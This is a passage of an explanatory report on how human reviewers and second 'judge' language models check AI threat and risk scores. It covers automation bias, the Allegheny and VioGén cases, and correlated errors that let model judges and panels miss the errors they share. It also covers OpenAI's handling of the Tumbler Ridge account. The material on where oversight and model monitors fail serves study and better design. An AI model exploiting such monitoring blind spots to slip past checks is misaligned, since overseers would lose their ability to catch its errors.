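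It is also unclear whether the workers made better decisions than the tool would have made alone. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) first calculated that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and that the workers using it were right for 46.5%. After the county sent better data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. The researchers no longer think their data can show which made better decisions.

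A different finding still held after the data changed. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, while the workers investigated 50.2% and 43.1%. This may be partly because workers discounted old records. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one worker dismisses a prison term from ten years ago as irrelevant to the family's present situation. Farber's criminologists likewise gave less weight to old violence than the language models did.

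A randomised trial of a similar tool in another US county provides better evidence that people can improve on a score. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) let teams of about five workers consult the tool for a random selection of families before deciding whether to investigate. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the teams investigated no more cases overall and no more of the high-scoring children. The teams' discussion notes suggest that workers with access to the tool paid more attention to facts it did not cover, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the tool would have done alone, but this estimate relies on modelling because no group left the decision to the tool. The tool worked as intended, so the trial can't show how often workers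 catch a faulty score.

### Automation bias, anchoring and algorithm aversion

The mistaken flags in Allegheny County may have caused automation bias, which researchers have studied since long before language models. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by calling the police about a joke because the model scored it as a threat. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem the system did not flag, for example by skimming a real threat because its score was low.

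Reviewers may miss wrong scores because they are saving attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own check when they are under heavy mental load. If a system is usually right, skipping the check saves effort and rarely does harm, so a reviewer with a long queue has a reason to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias also occurs with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

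Anchoring is a related effect in which people's judgments are pulled toward a number or answer they have already seen, even if they don't trust the machine or person it came from. Suppose a flaw deserves a CVSS score of 5.5 and the model gives it 9.5. A reviewer sees that the score is too high but lowers it only to 7.5. The override log records a correction, but a company that patches everything above 7.0 within a week would still patch this flaw sooner than its correct score requires.

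People can also make the opposite mistake and disregard a system's advice after seeing it get things wrong, even when it is more accurate than they are. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. In a review queue full of false alarms, it could lead reviewers to dismiss a correct flag along with the wrong ones. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common reason people stop using an automated aid.

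De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task affects which mistake is more common. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasts about people, where every method makes many mistakes. By this reasoning, reviewers would accept too many wrong ratings of software flaws and reject too many correct ratings of violence risk. However, the two groups of studies also differed in their participants and systems. Police officers in Spain deal with forecasts of violence, yet they reportedly almost always accept the computer's result.

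### Experiments with wrong model output

Field studies rarely show what a reviewer would have decided without seeing the score. In an experiment, researchers can ask people for a judgement both before and after they see the model's advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes such an experiment with medical experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The researchers focused on whether each estimate was above or below 25%, much as a threat score is compared with a threshold. The experts made 560 assessments with advice from an AI system, and in 67 of them they switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. The switch corrected the expert's mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38.

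The advice therefore did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, although a difference of nine cases could easily be chance. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). The share of wrong suggestions that experts accepted must be higher, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. Calculating that share requires the number of wrong suggestions.

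Time pressure seemed to make the harmful switches worse, leaving the final estimates further from the correct percentage, but it did not make such switches more common. A company that counted only its reviewers' wrong decisions would not see that the errors had grown.

Language models had a much larger influence on people who labelled text. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people online, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main task was to choose which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

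The researchers counted how many of the model's suggested themes at least three of the five people also chose. For GPT-4, the overlap was 40% when people hadn't seen the suggestions and 81% to 87% when they had, depending on how the screen presented them. Llama's suggestions had a similar effect, with an overlap of 65%.

| How people worked | GPT-4 themes chosen by at least 3 of 5 people | GPT-4 themes chosen by all 5 people |
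|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 40% | 8% |
| With GPT-4's suggestions | 81–87% | 28–38% |

The suggestions had the strongest effect on full agreement when the interface highlighted them in advance. When five reviewers agree, they may therefore be partly repeating the same model instead of giving five independent opinions. In the pathology experiment, by contrast, the experts gave their own estimates first and then rarely revised them across the threshold to agree with the AI. The tasks and participants differed too much to attribute this difference to the order alone.

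GPT-4's suggestions did not save time, either. People spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, partly because those who got suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness. The people with suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they failed the comprehension questions about as often as the others. A reviewer's confidence and the time they spend on a case may therefore be poor guides to whether they would catch an error.

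The labels also changed what the data seemed to show. People found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data when they worked without suggestions, and 19 when they saw GPT-4's text suggestions. If the theme had been "intends to harm someone", the same shift would have raised the number of excerpts labeled as threats from four to 19.

This shows that the model changed people's answers, but not that it made them worse. The themes were open to interpretation, and the suggestions may have reminded people of something they had overlooked. The participants were crowdworkers, and Schroeder and colleagues think experts might resist the suggestions more often. Still, many threat assessments leave similar room for interpretation, and a person who could defend either of two ratings has little reason to reject the one already shown. This ambiguity is one reason CVSS users often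 disagree with their own earlier ratings.

The experiment also shows why reviewed scores make a poor reference for judging the model that produced them. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both the share of the model's labels that are right and the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons.

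Overrides can also make decisions worse. Cheng and Chouldechova describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which online participants made predictions about criminal defendants with the help of a risk score. The participants' predictions were less accurate than the score, and they couldn't judge their own accuracy or the score's.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. This fits the hotline trial, in which Grimon and Mills' workers had information that the tool lacked. It also suggests that human review may become less useful as models get better at assessment, unless reviewers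 have evidence that the models don't.

Unlike the tool used in Allegheny County, language models can write reasons for their scores, which complicates review. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some settings but reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. If reviewers can search the conversation, they can easily check a rationale that quotes the sentence "I bought the gun yesterday". A rationale that describes the writer's tone as "consistent with escalating hostility" is much harder to check, and its fluent wording may make a weak judgement more convincing.

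These experiments are good evidence that a displayed answer can change a person's judgement. But the participants were medical experts and crowdworkers whose tasks differed from those of a security analyst or content reviewer, so the results don't show what share of wrong scores a security team or chat service would catch.

### When real threats are rare

Most cases in threat review are harmless, which may make reviewers more likely to miss the dangerous ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely found a target became more likely to answer that there was none, even though the targets were no harder to see.

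Security teams look for even rarer targets. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a negligible fraction are real compromises. Threats are more common in a flagged queue than in unfiltered traffic, but most of the queue in the million-conversation example was still harmless. If the reviewers dismissed one in five of the 95 real threats in that queue, they would miss 19, nearly four times as many as the five the model missed.

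It is unclear how far the result for images applies to text. Someone who reads a two-line message to the end can't overlook a threat the way a screener overlooks a knife under a laptop, but they can still misjudge it. After 50 jokes about killing a brother, a real threat may look like another joke. Reviewing long material is more like visual search, because a reviewer with 600 chat messages or a week of login records has to decide where to look and when to stop. The reviewer is likely to stop sooner if earlier searches found nothing.

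Wrong scores may also be rare targets. Suppose a model improves from ten wrong scores in 100 to one. A reviewer who checks 100 scores a day would then encounter about one error a day instead of ten. If reviewers behave as people do in visual search, they will miss a larger share of the remaining errors. The improvement would still be worth having because there are far fewer errors to miss, but a catch rate measured with the old model would overstate the share of errors reviewers catch with the new one. The image experiments don't show how large this effect would be for threat scores.

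### Police and the VioGén score

VioGén, the Spanish police's system for partner violence cases, has become a standard example of reviewers who rarely disagree with a computer. Police fill in a risk assessment form, and a fairly simple formula turns the answers into a risk level, which determines how they protect the woman. Protection ranges from occasional checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers can raise the level by hand, but that a 2014 study found they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

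The same figure appears in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms. A reporter cautions in The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) that Eticas had limited data. A newspaper article reproduced in the AI Incident Database says that the government has neither published comprehensive data on how well the system works nor allowed an outside audit of the algorithm. The repeated 95% may therefore come from a single old study.

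The system has also changed since 2014. In January 2025, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) established a new protocol for assessing and managing the risk. *Datos estadísticos* (2026), the official statistics for May 2026, lists four risk levels, from low to extreme, each with compulsory protection measures. Officers might override the assigned level more or less often than they did under the old rules.

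Even if the 95% is right, we can't tell from it how many errors the officers caught. Suppose they assess 10,000 cases and change 500 results. If those 500 were the only wrong results, the officers caught every error. If 2,000 were wrong, they caught at most a quarter. The catch rate can't be higher than the share of results that officers change divided by the share that are wrong, and it will be lower if some of the changes are mistakes.

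A Spanish court case shows that changing the result can also do harm. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a woman who reported her husband and asked for a protection order. The algorithm rated her risk as low, and the officers lowered it to "not appreciated", meaning they saw no particular risk, without making further inquiries. In 2020, the court found against the interior ministry because the Civil Guard had protected her inadequately.

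Researchers can't easily tell what the officers in other cases should have noticed. ABC News reports that 274 women registered in the system have been killed, dozens of them after a rating of low or no risk. The number of deaths alone doesn't show whether each rating contradicted evidence in the file or was reasonable given what the police knew at the time.

In Allegheny County, workers and supervisors disagreed with the tool much more often. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports 61% agreement with the flags for automatic investigation over the two years to November 2018. The county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) says supervisors still regularly override the defaults for both high-risk and low-risk cases. The 61% figure covers only cases with a default,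 so it isn't directly comparable with the 95% for all VioGén results.

The two groups also work with different information. An Allegheny worker has heard the call and can open records that the tool may have misread. In Spain, the police supply the answers on the form, so an officer may have little other information to contradict the result. Experience may also have had opposite effects in the two groups. Senior Allegheny workers, who had learned the job without a score, followed the scores less closely. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has long worked on VioGén, told ABC News that officers with a lot of experience of the tool tend to trust it.

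Trusting the tool may be reasonable if officers can't predict violence better themselves. In *DARAT*, their record of a British tool for domestic abuse cases, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police state that officers cannot accurately assess the risk of future harm without a tool. The forces had an interest in justifying their new system, but if they are right, asking officers to overrule it on instinct would probably lead to many mistaken overrides. Officers could still correct factual errors, for example if the form lists a suspect as still in prison when they left last week.

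### Which wrong scores reviewers catch

The evidence that human reviewers catch wrong scores is strongest when the score conflicts with information the reviewer can see. The evidence is weaker for cases less like those at the Allegheny hotline.

| Kind of wrong score | What reviewers tend to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Too low, with contrary facts in the records | Often make the right decision anyway | Shown in Allegheny County, but without a controlled experiment |
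| Too high, with no obvious clue | Often leave it | Suggested by the same data |
| A plausible answer in an unclear case | Often accept it | Shown for themes in text, inferred for threat scores |
| A rare threat among many harmless cases | Miss it more often | Shown for images, inferred for text |
| Based on facts missing from the file | Cannot catch it from the file | Follows from the missing evidence |

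Some language-model errors should be easy for reviewers to catch, although none of these studies tested this. For example, Mixtral's conclusion about a patient's suicidal thoughts contradicted its own reasoning. A reviewer who reads both needs no special training to notice the contradiction, but one who sees only the final rating, or stops reading after the conclusion, has no reason to suspect an error.

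A wrong rating of "low" for attack complexity is harder to notice because most flaws deserve that rating. A reviewer who has approved "low" for the last 20 flaws would have to find the unusual condition that makes the next attack difficult, such as a setting that few companies use. Reviewers will probably miss many errors of this kind.

Reviewers also make errors, as the expert in the insider-risk study did, so when a reviewer and a model disagree, either could be wrong. To override a score, a reviewer needs a reason that someone else can check, such as a date, a log entry or a sentence the model misread.

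Reviewers can't catch a wrong score by reading carefully when the description omits a fact that the score depends on. The description of the server flaw, for example, left out the need to log in. To catch that error, a reviewer would have to test the software or ask the company that makes it.

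## Can a second language model do the checking instead?

A model judge, which is a language model that checks or grades another model's output, can catch some of that model's errors, but not the ones both models make. This is a serious limit because current models tend to go wrong on the same cases. In a 2026 test of leading models from three companies, when one model chose a wrong answer, another chose the same one 64% of the time.

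### The case for a model judge

The main arguments for using a second model are cost and coverage. People are too slow and expensive to read all of a large service's conversations, but a second model can read every one, including those the first model did not flag.

*Scalable Threat Detection in Customer Interactions Using LLMs and LLM-as-Judge Framework* (Presto, 2026) describes a contact centre with about 10,000 customer calls a day, where a language model gives each call a threat score. People checked a sample of the scores by hand, but this took too much work to continue, so Presto proposes using language models as judges for routine monitoring.

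Having a judge model check every conversation can still create work for human reviewers. In the earlier example, the first model missed five threats among about 999,000 unflagged conversations. If the judge finds all five but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, reviewers get about 1,000 more false alarms.

Human scorers also make mistakes, as the CVSS users and the insider-risk expert did, so a model judge doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. It can also look for mistakes in reviewers' work instead of replacing the reviewers. A model with fixed settings usually gives more consistent answers than a person, but its errors can be consistent too, as Mixtral's were on suicide risk.

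### When two models make the same mistake

Suppose a model assessor decides whether each of 1,000 messages is a threat and gets 100 of them wrong. A model judge, which also errs 10% of the time, gives its own verdict on each message, and a person reads only the messages on which the two disagree. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the models always agree when both are wrong about a message, so the person never sees it.

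If the models' errors are independent, the judge repeats 10% of the assessor's errors, or 10 messages. The other 90 errors show up as disagreements. The errors of real models are usually correlated. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors reveal nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that both err on exactly the same messages. With a correlation of 0.5, the share of all messages that both models get wrong is:

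0.10² + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.055

That is 55 messages, so the judge repeats 55% of the assessor's errors.

| Out of 1,000 messages | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 810 | 855 |
| Models disagree, so a person reads the message | 180 | 90 |
| Both models wrong | 10 | 55 |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.0% |

A company that looked only at agreement would prefer the correlated pair. Its two models agree more often and give the person half as much to read, but they miss more than five times as many errors. For the same reason, the fact that Meng and colleagues' four model labellers rarely disagreed is weak evidence that their labels were right.

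On a scale with more than two levels, two models that are both wrong could give different scores, and the disagreement would expose some of these errors. But models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

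### How often current models share errors

The assumed correlation of 0.5 is close to what researchers have measured. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test. The models were right about 92% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60 and average accuracy fell to 71%. The majority vote was right on 68% of those pairs, no better than the average single model.

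Using a judge from another company doesn't solve the problem. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

Part of the correlation arises because some cases are hard for every leading model. When the researchers adjusted for this, the average correlation fell from about 0.47 to 0.28 on RewardBench and from 0.42 to 0.19 on the safety data. This helps explain the shared errors but doesn't make them easier to find, because when both models miss a subtle threat, both still score it as harmless.

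Small open models share far fewer errors with leading models, with a correlation of only 0.07 on RewardBench. However, they were right only 66% of the time. A rough calculation from these figures shows the trade-off. Suppose a leading model gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong:

| Second model | Cases where the two disagree | First model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | about 65 | about 32 of 80 |
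| A small open model | about 350 | about 44 of 80 |

A person would have to read about 280 more cases to find 12 more errors. The small model provides more independent evidence, but most of its disagreements come from its own mistakes.

The task in Kim and colleagues' study closest to scoring a threat is rating how well a CV fits a job, because in both the model reads a document and gives a score. They measured how far 20 models' ratings were from human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Mistakes in the human ratings would raise this figure, because a wrong human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

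### Does a larger panel help?

Adding more judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, a standard formula estimates how many independent votes they are worth:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers. The models read two sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

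When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong. Some of these errors may be defensible, because the reference was the majority answer of 100 people and some items were ambiguous. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46, so this didn't make the judges more independent.

Kohli estimates that groups of human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent votes on the same kinds of task. The comparison with models is biased towards people, because a mistake shared by most annotators would have become the reference answer. Still, it suggests that a second person may add more independent evidence than a second model.

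A panel can be useful even if its votes overlap. In *SynthAVE*, a test of labels for online shopping, the 2026 study's 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any judge alone. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge did at least as well as the panel. A company therefore needs to test on its own cases whether a panel does better than its best member.

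Correlated votes can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. If a company uses ten judges to compare two threat assessors on 100 cases, it gets 1,000 votes, but they cover only 100 cases. In one part of Hossain and colleagues' data, treating every vote as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of such comparisons, compared with 52% when each case was treated as one observation.

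When models make the same error, their confidence doesn't reliably reveal it. In a small test of 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. All four models in the test got six of the questions wrong.

### Model judges in two threat systems

Two recent papers use language models to check threat assessments, but neither reports how often the models' judgements agree with experts'. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reads an application's source code, lists ways to attack it and breaks each attack into steps. The system links each step to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and proposes a defence.

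Three model raters scored all 3,551 items that the system produced for seven sample applications. One was told to be critical, another to penalise anything the application's design didn't support, and the third to look for gaps and invented content. A verifier then started from the middle score and could lower it only by naming a specific defect. The threat descriptions averaged 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the panel accepted only 29% of the links to attack techniques.

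The raters agreed on 90% of their verdicts about these links, which shows that the method gives fairly stable results. It doesn't show that the results are correct, because the raters ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that had written the threats. They also worked from the same description of the application as the system. If that description left out a database, neither the system nor the raters would detect that threats to it were missing.

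Leo and colleagues tried to address the first problem by having a judge from another model family re-score 56 items. On the five-level ratings, the judge came within one level of the panel 97.6% of the time but gave exactly the same rating only about half the time. Coming within one level is fairly easy on this scale, since a judge that always wrote "good" would be within one level of "excellent", "good" and "acceptable". For the links to attack techniques, the reported agreement of 85.7% is based on only 14 verdicts, 12 of which agreed.

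Experts are meant to confirm or correct the panel's scores, but the published figures come from the panel, and the researchers are still collecting the experts' labels. The validation therefore shows that the scoring is repeatable and that a second model gives broadly similar results, but it does not test whether security experts would accept the threats.

The shared model matters most in the paper's comparison of two ways to choose attack techniques. ThreatForest uses a separate program that matches texts by similarity, and the panel accepted 29% of that program's choices. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the techniques instead, the panel accepted 63%. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that shared blind spots could have inflated the second figure, but point out that the same panel judged both methods. Using the same panel doesn't remove the bias, because only Claude's choices came from the model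 the panel also used. Claude was probably better, since the matching program made some obvious mistakes, but the 63% may be too high.

Presto's contact-centre system has a similar weakness. Its threat model gives each call a score from 0 to 100, grouped into five levels, and writes both a neutral and a threat-focused summary. Without seeing the score, judges from other model families copy out any words that suggest a threat, then use a written rubric to choose a level. For example, "you'll regret this" without a clear target counts as low, while a threat with a weapon or a specific plan counts as very high.

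The judges in the reported comparison read the summaries instead of the full calls. Suppose a caller says, "I know what time your meter reader gets to my street," and both summaries mention only a complaint about meter readings. The judges would agree with a low score because they never saw the threat. The design also allows judges to read full transcripts, which would avoid this problem.

Presto reports that the judges agreed with the threat model on 84% to 87% of calls, but it describes the results as "simulated but representative values", so they don't measure how the system performed. The results are also inconsistent. In one comparison, the model and the judge disagree on 15.7% of calls, but the average gap across all calls is 0.52 levels. For both figures to be right, the disagreements would have to average more than three levels, although the paper describes most of them as minor.

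The paper's "overall model accuracy" of 85.1% also refers to agreement with a judge. The only reported comparison with people is the earlier manual check, which found the threat model about 93% accurate. If most calls are harmless, even that figure is weak evidence of how many threats the model misses. The design also has two experts score 200 to 500 transcripts, which would be a much better test, but the paper reports no results from it.

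The contact-centre paper explains how to set up model judges, including useful safeguards such as requiring quotations, but it does not show that the judges would catch a wrong threat score.

### Finding errors without an answer key

Evidence from scientific peer review suggests that some models are poor at finding errors when they aren't told where to look. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. In a separate test, 55 of the papers contained a total of 145 deliberate errors. For example, a paper might give a method's speedup as 2.25 times in its results but 2.5 times in its abstract.

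The two models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and neither noticed any case in which the text reversed a trend shown elsewhere in the paper. A short instruction to cross-check the paper's claims raised the share of errors found to 22.2%. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway.

The models were also poor at telling good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted papers 6.8. When the models read the text without figures, their averages ranged only from 7.0 to 7.2 across the groups of papers. A model that judged threat assessments this way would approve careless ones almost as readily as good ones.

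Alharbi tested only two models, both older than the leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study. Newer models may find more errors. The human reviewers hadn't read the versions with inserted errors, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have done better. Scientific papers are also much longer than most threat reports, so a model has more places to overlook a contradiction.

Judging harm directly can be difficult too. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, prompted three small models to produce harmful content, such as discriminatory language and invasions of privacy, and had people rank the results. Three large models judged the same content, and their agreement with the people was low to moderate. The large models were the leading ones of 2025 or earlier. The low agreement may also partly reflect how much people differ about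 harm.

### When a model judge works better

Alharbi's study also gives a good example of a model judging well. Pixtral-Large found at most 18% of the inserted errors when it reviewed papers with an ordinary prompt. The same model then judged whether each review had identified a particular error. It had a fixed answer key, and a review counted as correct only if it gave both the location and the nature of the error. A human checker agreed with 92.1% of the judge's verdicts in a sample of 63.

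The second task was much easier because the judge knew what to look for and had a clear rule for deciding. In threat assessment, companies can similarly ask a judge whether the description says that an attacker needs an account, instead of asking whether a CVSS score is right. The judge can answer by quoting a sentence, which a person can check in seconds. But if the description doesn't mention whether an account is needed, the judge has no more to go on than the first model did.

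Common types of case are also safer to leave to a model judge. Presto cites research in which model judges came close to human ratings of summaries and chatbot conversations. But good average results can hide errors on unusual cases, as GPT-5's did on attack complexity. A company could let a judge check routine software flaws and have people keep checking the rare types that it often gets wrong.

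To know which types those are, the company needs reference scores that people have checked. Another model's answers are a poor substitute. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes. It also understates the accuracy of stronger models by marking some of their right answers as wrong. With enough human labels, a company can measure these errors and correct the judge's totals.

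Some of those labels must come from cases on which the models agree. In the 1,000-message example, a random sample of 100 such cases would contain about one error if the models' errors were independent, and about six if the correlation were 0.5. People checking the sample should score the messages before seeing either model's verdict, because otherwise they may repeat a mistake the models share.

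## What happened when reviewers judged flagged threats in deployed services?

In the best-known case, OpenAI staff reviewed the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The company banned her, but nobody called the police, and eight months later she killed eight people. The dispute since then has mostly been about how sure a company must be before it calls the police, and who in the company decides.

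### How OpenAI handles a flagged conversation

OpenAI described its review process in April 2026, two months after the attack, so its staff may have worked differently in 2025. OpenAI's detection systems include language models, simpler classifiers, blocklists and hash matching, which recognises copies of known files by their digital fingerprints. When these systems flag something, trained staff read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. If they find a serious violation, the company closes the account. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

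Staff can ban a user based only on what the user has already done, but to decide whether to call the police, they also have to predict what the user will do next. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT to write a threatening letter to his neighbour. The request breaks the rules whether or not he would ever hurt anyone, so staff could ban him within minutes without knowing how dangerous he is.

A ban also prevents the company from seeing whether the man becomes more violent, unless he returns on another account and somebody recognises him. A ban without a referral therefore protects the service more than the neighbour.

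OpenAI's rule for police referrals requires an imminent and credible risk to others. Mental health and behavioural experts help staff with difficult cases. The criteria are flexible because a user who plans violence may never mention the target, the means and the timing.

Suppose a user writes for three weeks about how much he hates his former colleagues, then says he is done waiting and asks when their office opens. He has named a target but no weapon or date. Staff couldn't refer him under a checklist that required all three, but they could under more flexible criteria. With flexible criteria, staff rely more on their own judgement, so two people may reach different decisions about the same user. Clinicians have the same problem when they form an overall view from the HCR-20's factors.

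### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI closed an account on which the teenager had discussed scenarios involving gun violence. The Wall Street Journal later revealed that some worried employees had urged OpenAI to alert the authorities and that the company chose not to, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026).

She also used a second account. According to Mother Jones, her conversations about guns and mass shootings continued until February 2026. On 10 February, she killed two relatives at home and six people at the local secondary school, then herself. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had found the second account only after the shooter's identity was known.

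The public learned of the June decision from the Journal 11 days after the attack. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive apologised in April because the company had not notified the police.

Accounts differ on how many employees wanted to call the police. In Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The mother of a wounded pupil put the number at 12. Both could be right if other employees supported the two reviewers, but no court has tested either claim.

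The parties also disagree about who made the decision. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by a veteran political strategist, overruled recommendations to alert the police, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI denies the claims and maintains that the case did not meet its threshold for notifying the police.

OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy testified to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in 2024. According to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, he said that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning, and that experts on its legal team make these judgement calls. Head Topics, a news aggregator, gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge attack, so its summary of his evidence may also be imprecise. Even if the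 summary is accurate, it doesn't establish who made the final decision in June 2025.

### Which decision went wrong?

Detection worked in June 2025, because the account reached people who could act on it, so a more accurate model assessor would have made little difference then. Detection seems to have failed later, when OpenAI did not recognise the same person on another account. If it had, reviewers could have decided again, with the earlier ban as additional evidence.

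The attack alone doesn't prove that the June decision was unreasonable, because other users may have written similar things and never hurt anyone. To judge the decision fairly, someone would have to find all the accounts that looked like hers in June 2025 and count how many of those users later became violent. OpenAI has the conversations for such a study but would need the police or courts to supply most of the outcomes.

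The word "imminent" may matter a great deal here, because a threshold written for emergencies can exclude someone who is very dangerous but not yet ready to act. A reviewer in June who took "imminent" to mean within days or weeks would have been correct to answer no under the rule, even knowing that the user would attack a school in eight months.

The decision therefore has several possible explanations. The staff who assessed the account may have underestimated the risk. They may have recognised it but worked under a rule with too high a threshold. Or they may have concluded that the account met the rule, but someone more senior overruled them. If employees did urge the company to call the police, the first explanation is less likely, though those employees may not have been the ones who assessed the account.

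Internal records could settle much of this, especially the reviewers' notes, the criteria in force that month and the name of whoever made the decision. Chiang (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* that the plaintiffs are seeking all of OpenAI's internal documents on its decision not to inform the police.

OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the user's activity on the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, Infobae reports. They added that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

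These figures are of little use in judging the June decision. They cover a period that extends well past June 2025, so they can't describe only the account that OpenAI closed that month, and reviewers could not have read messages she had not yet written. The lack of any mention of the school is also weak evidence that she was harmless, because OpenAI's criteria now allow for users who never mention a target. It may matter more to the legal question of whether the company could have foreseen this particular attack.

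An account's record can also be too long for reviewers to read in full. The province and the school district say that this account's full history contains more than 29,000 messages on over 4,000 pages. That is far more than OpenAI's figure of 10,000, perhaps because it includes ChatGPT's replies. At ten seconds a message, reading it all would take one person about 80 hours, or two working weeks. Staff reviewing an account this size have to rely on excerpts and can miss the decisive message, as Mixtral may have done when it scored young people's suicide risk from selected passages.

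### The lawsuits and Canadian policy

By 20 November 2026, OpenAI and its chief executive faced 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California over the attack. Victims' families filed the first seven in April. Their lawyers chose California partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about 470,000 Canadian dollars. Pupils and staff who had witnessed the attack filed another 30 in September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier at the time blamed OpenAI for these suits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

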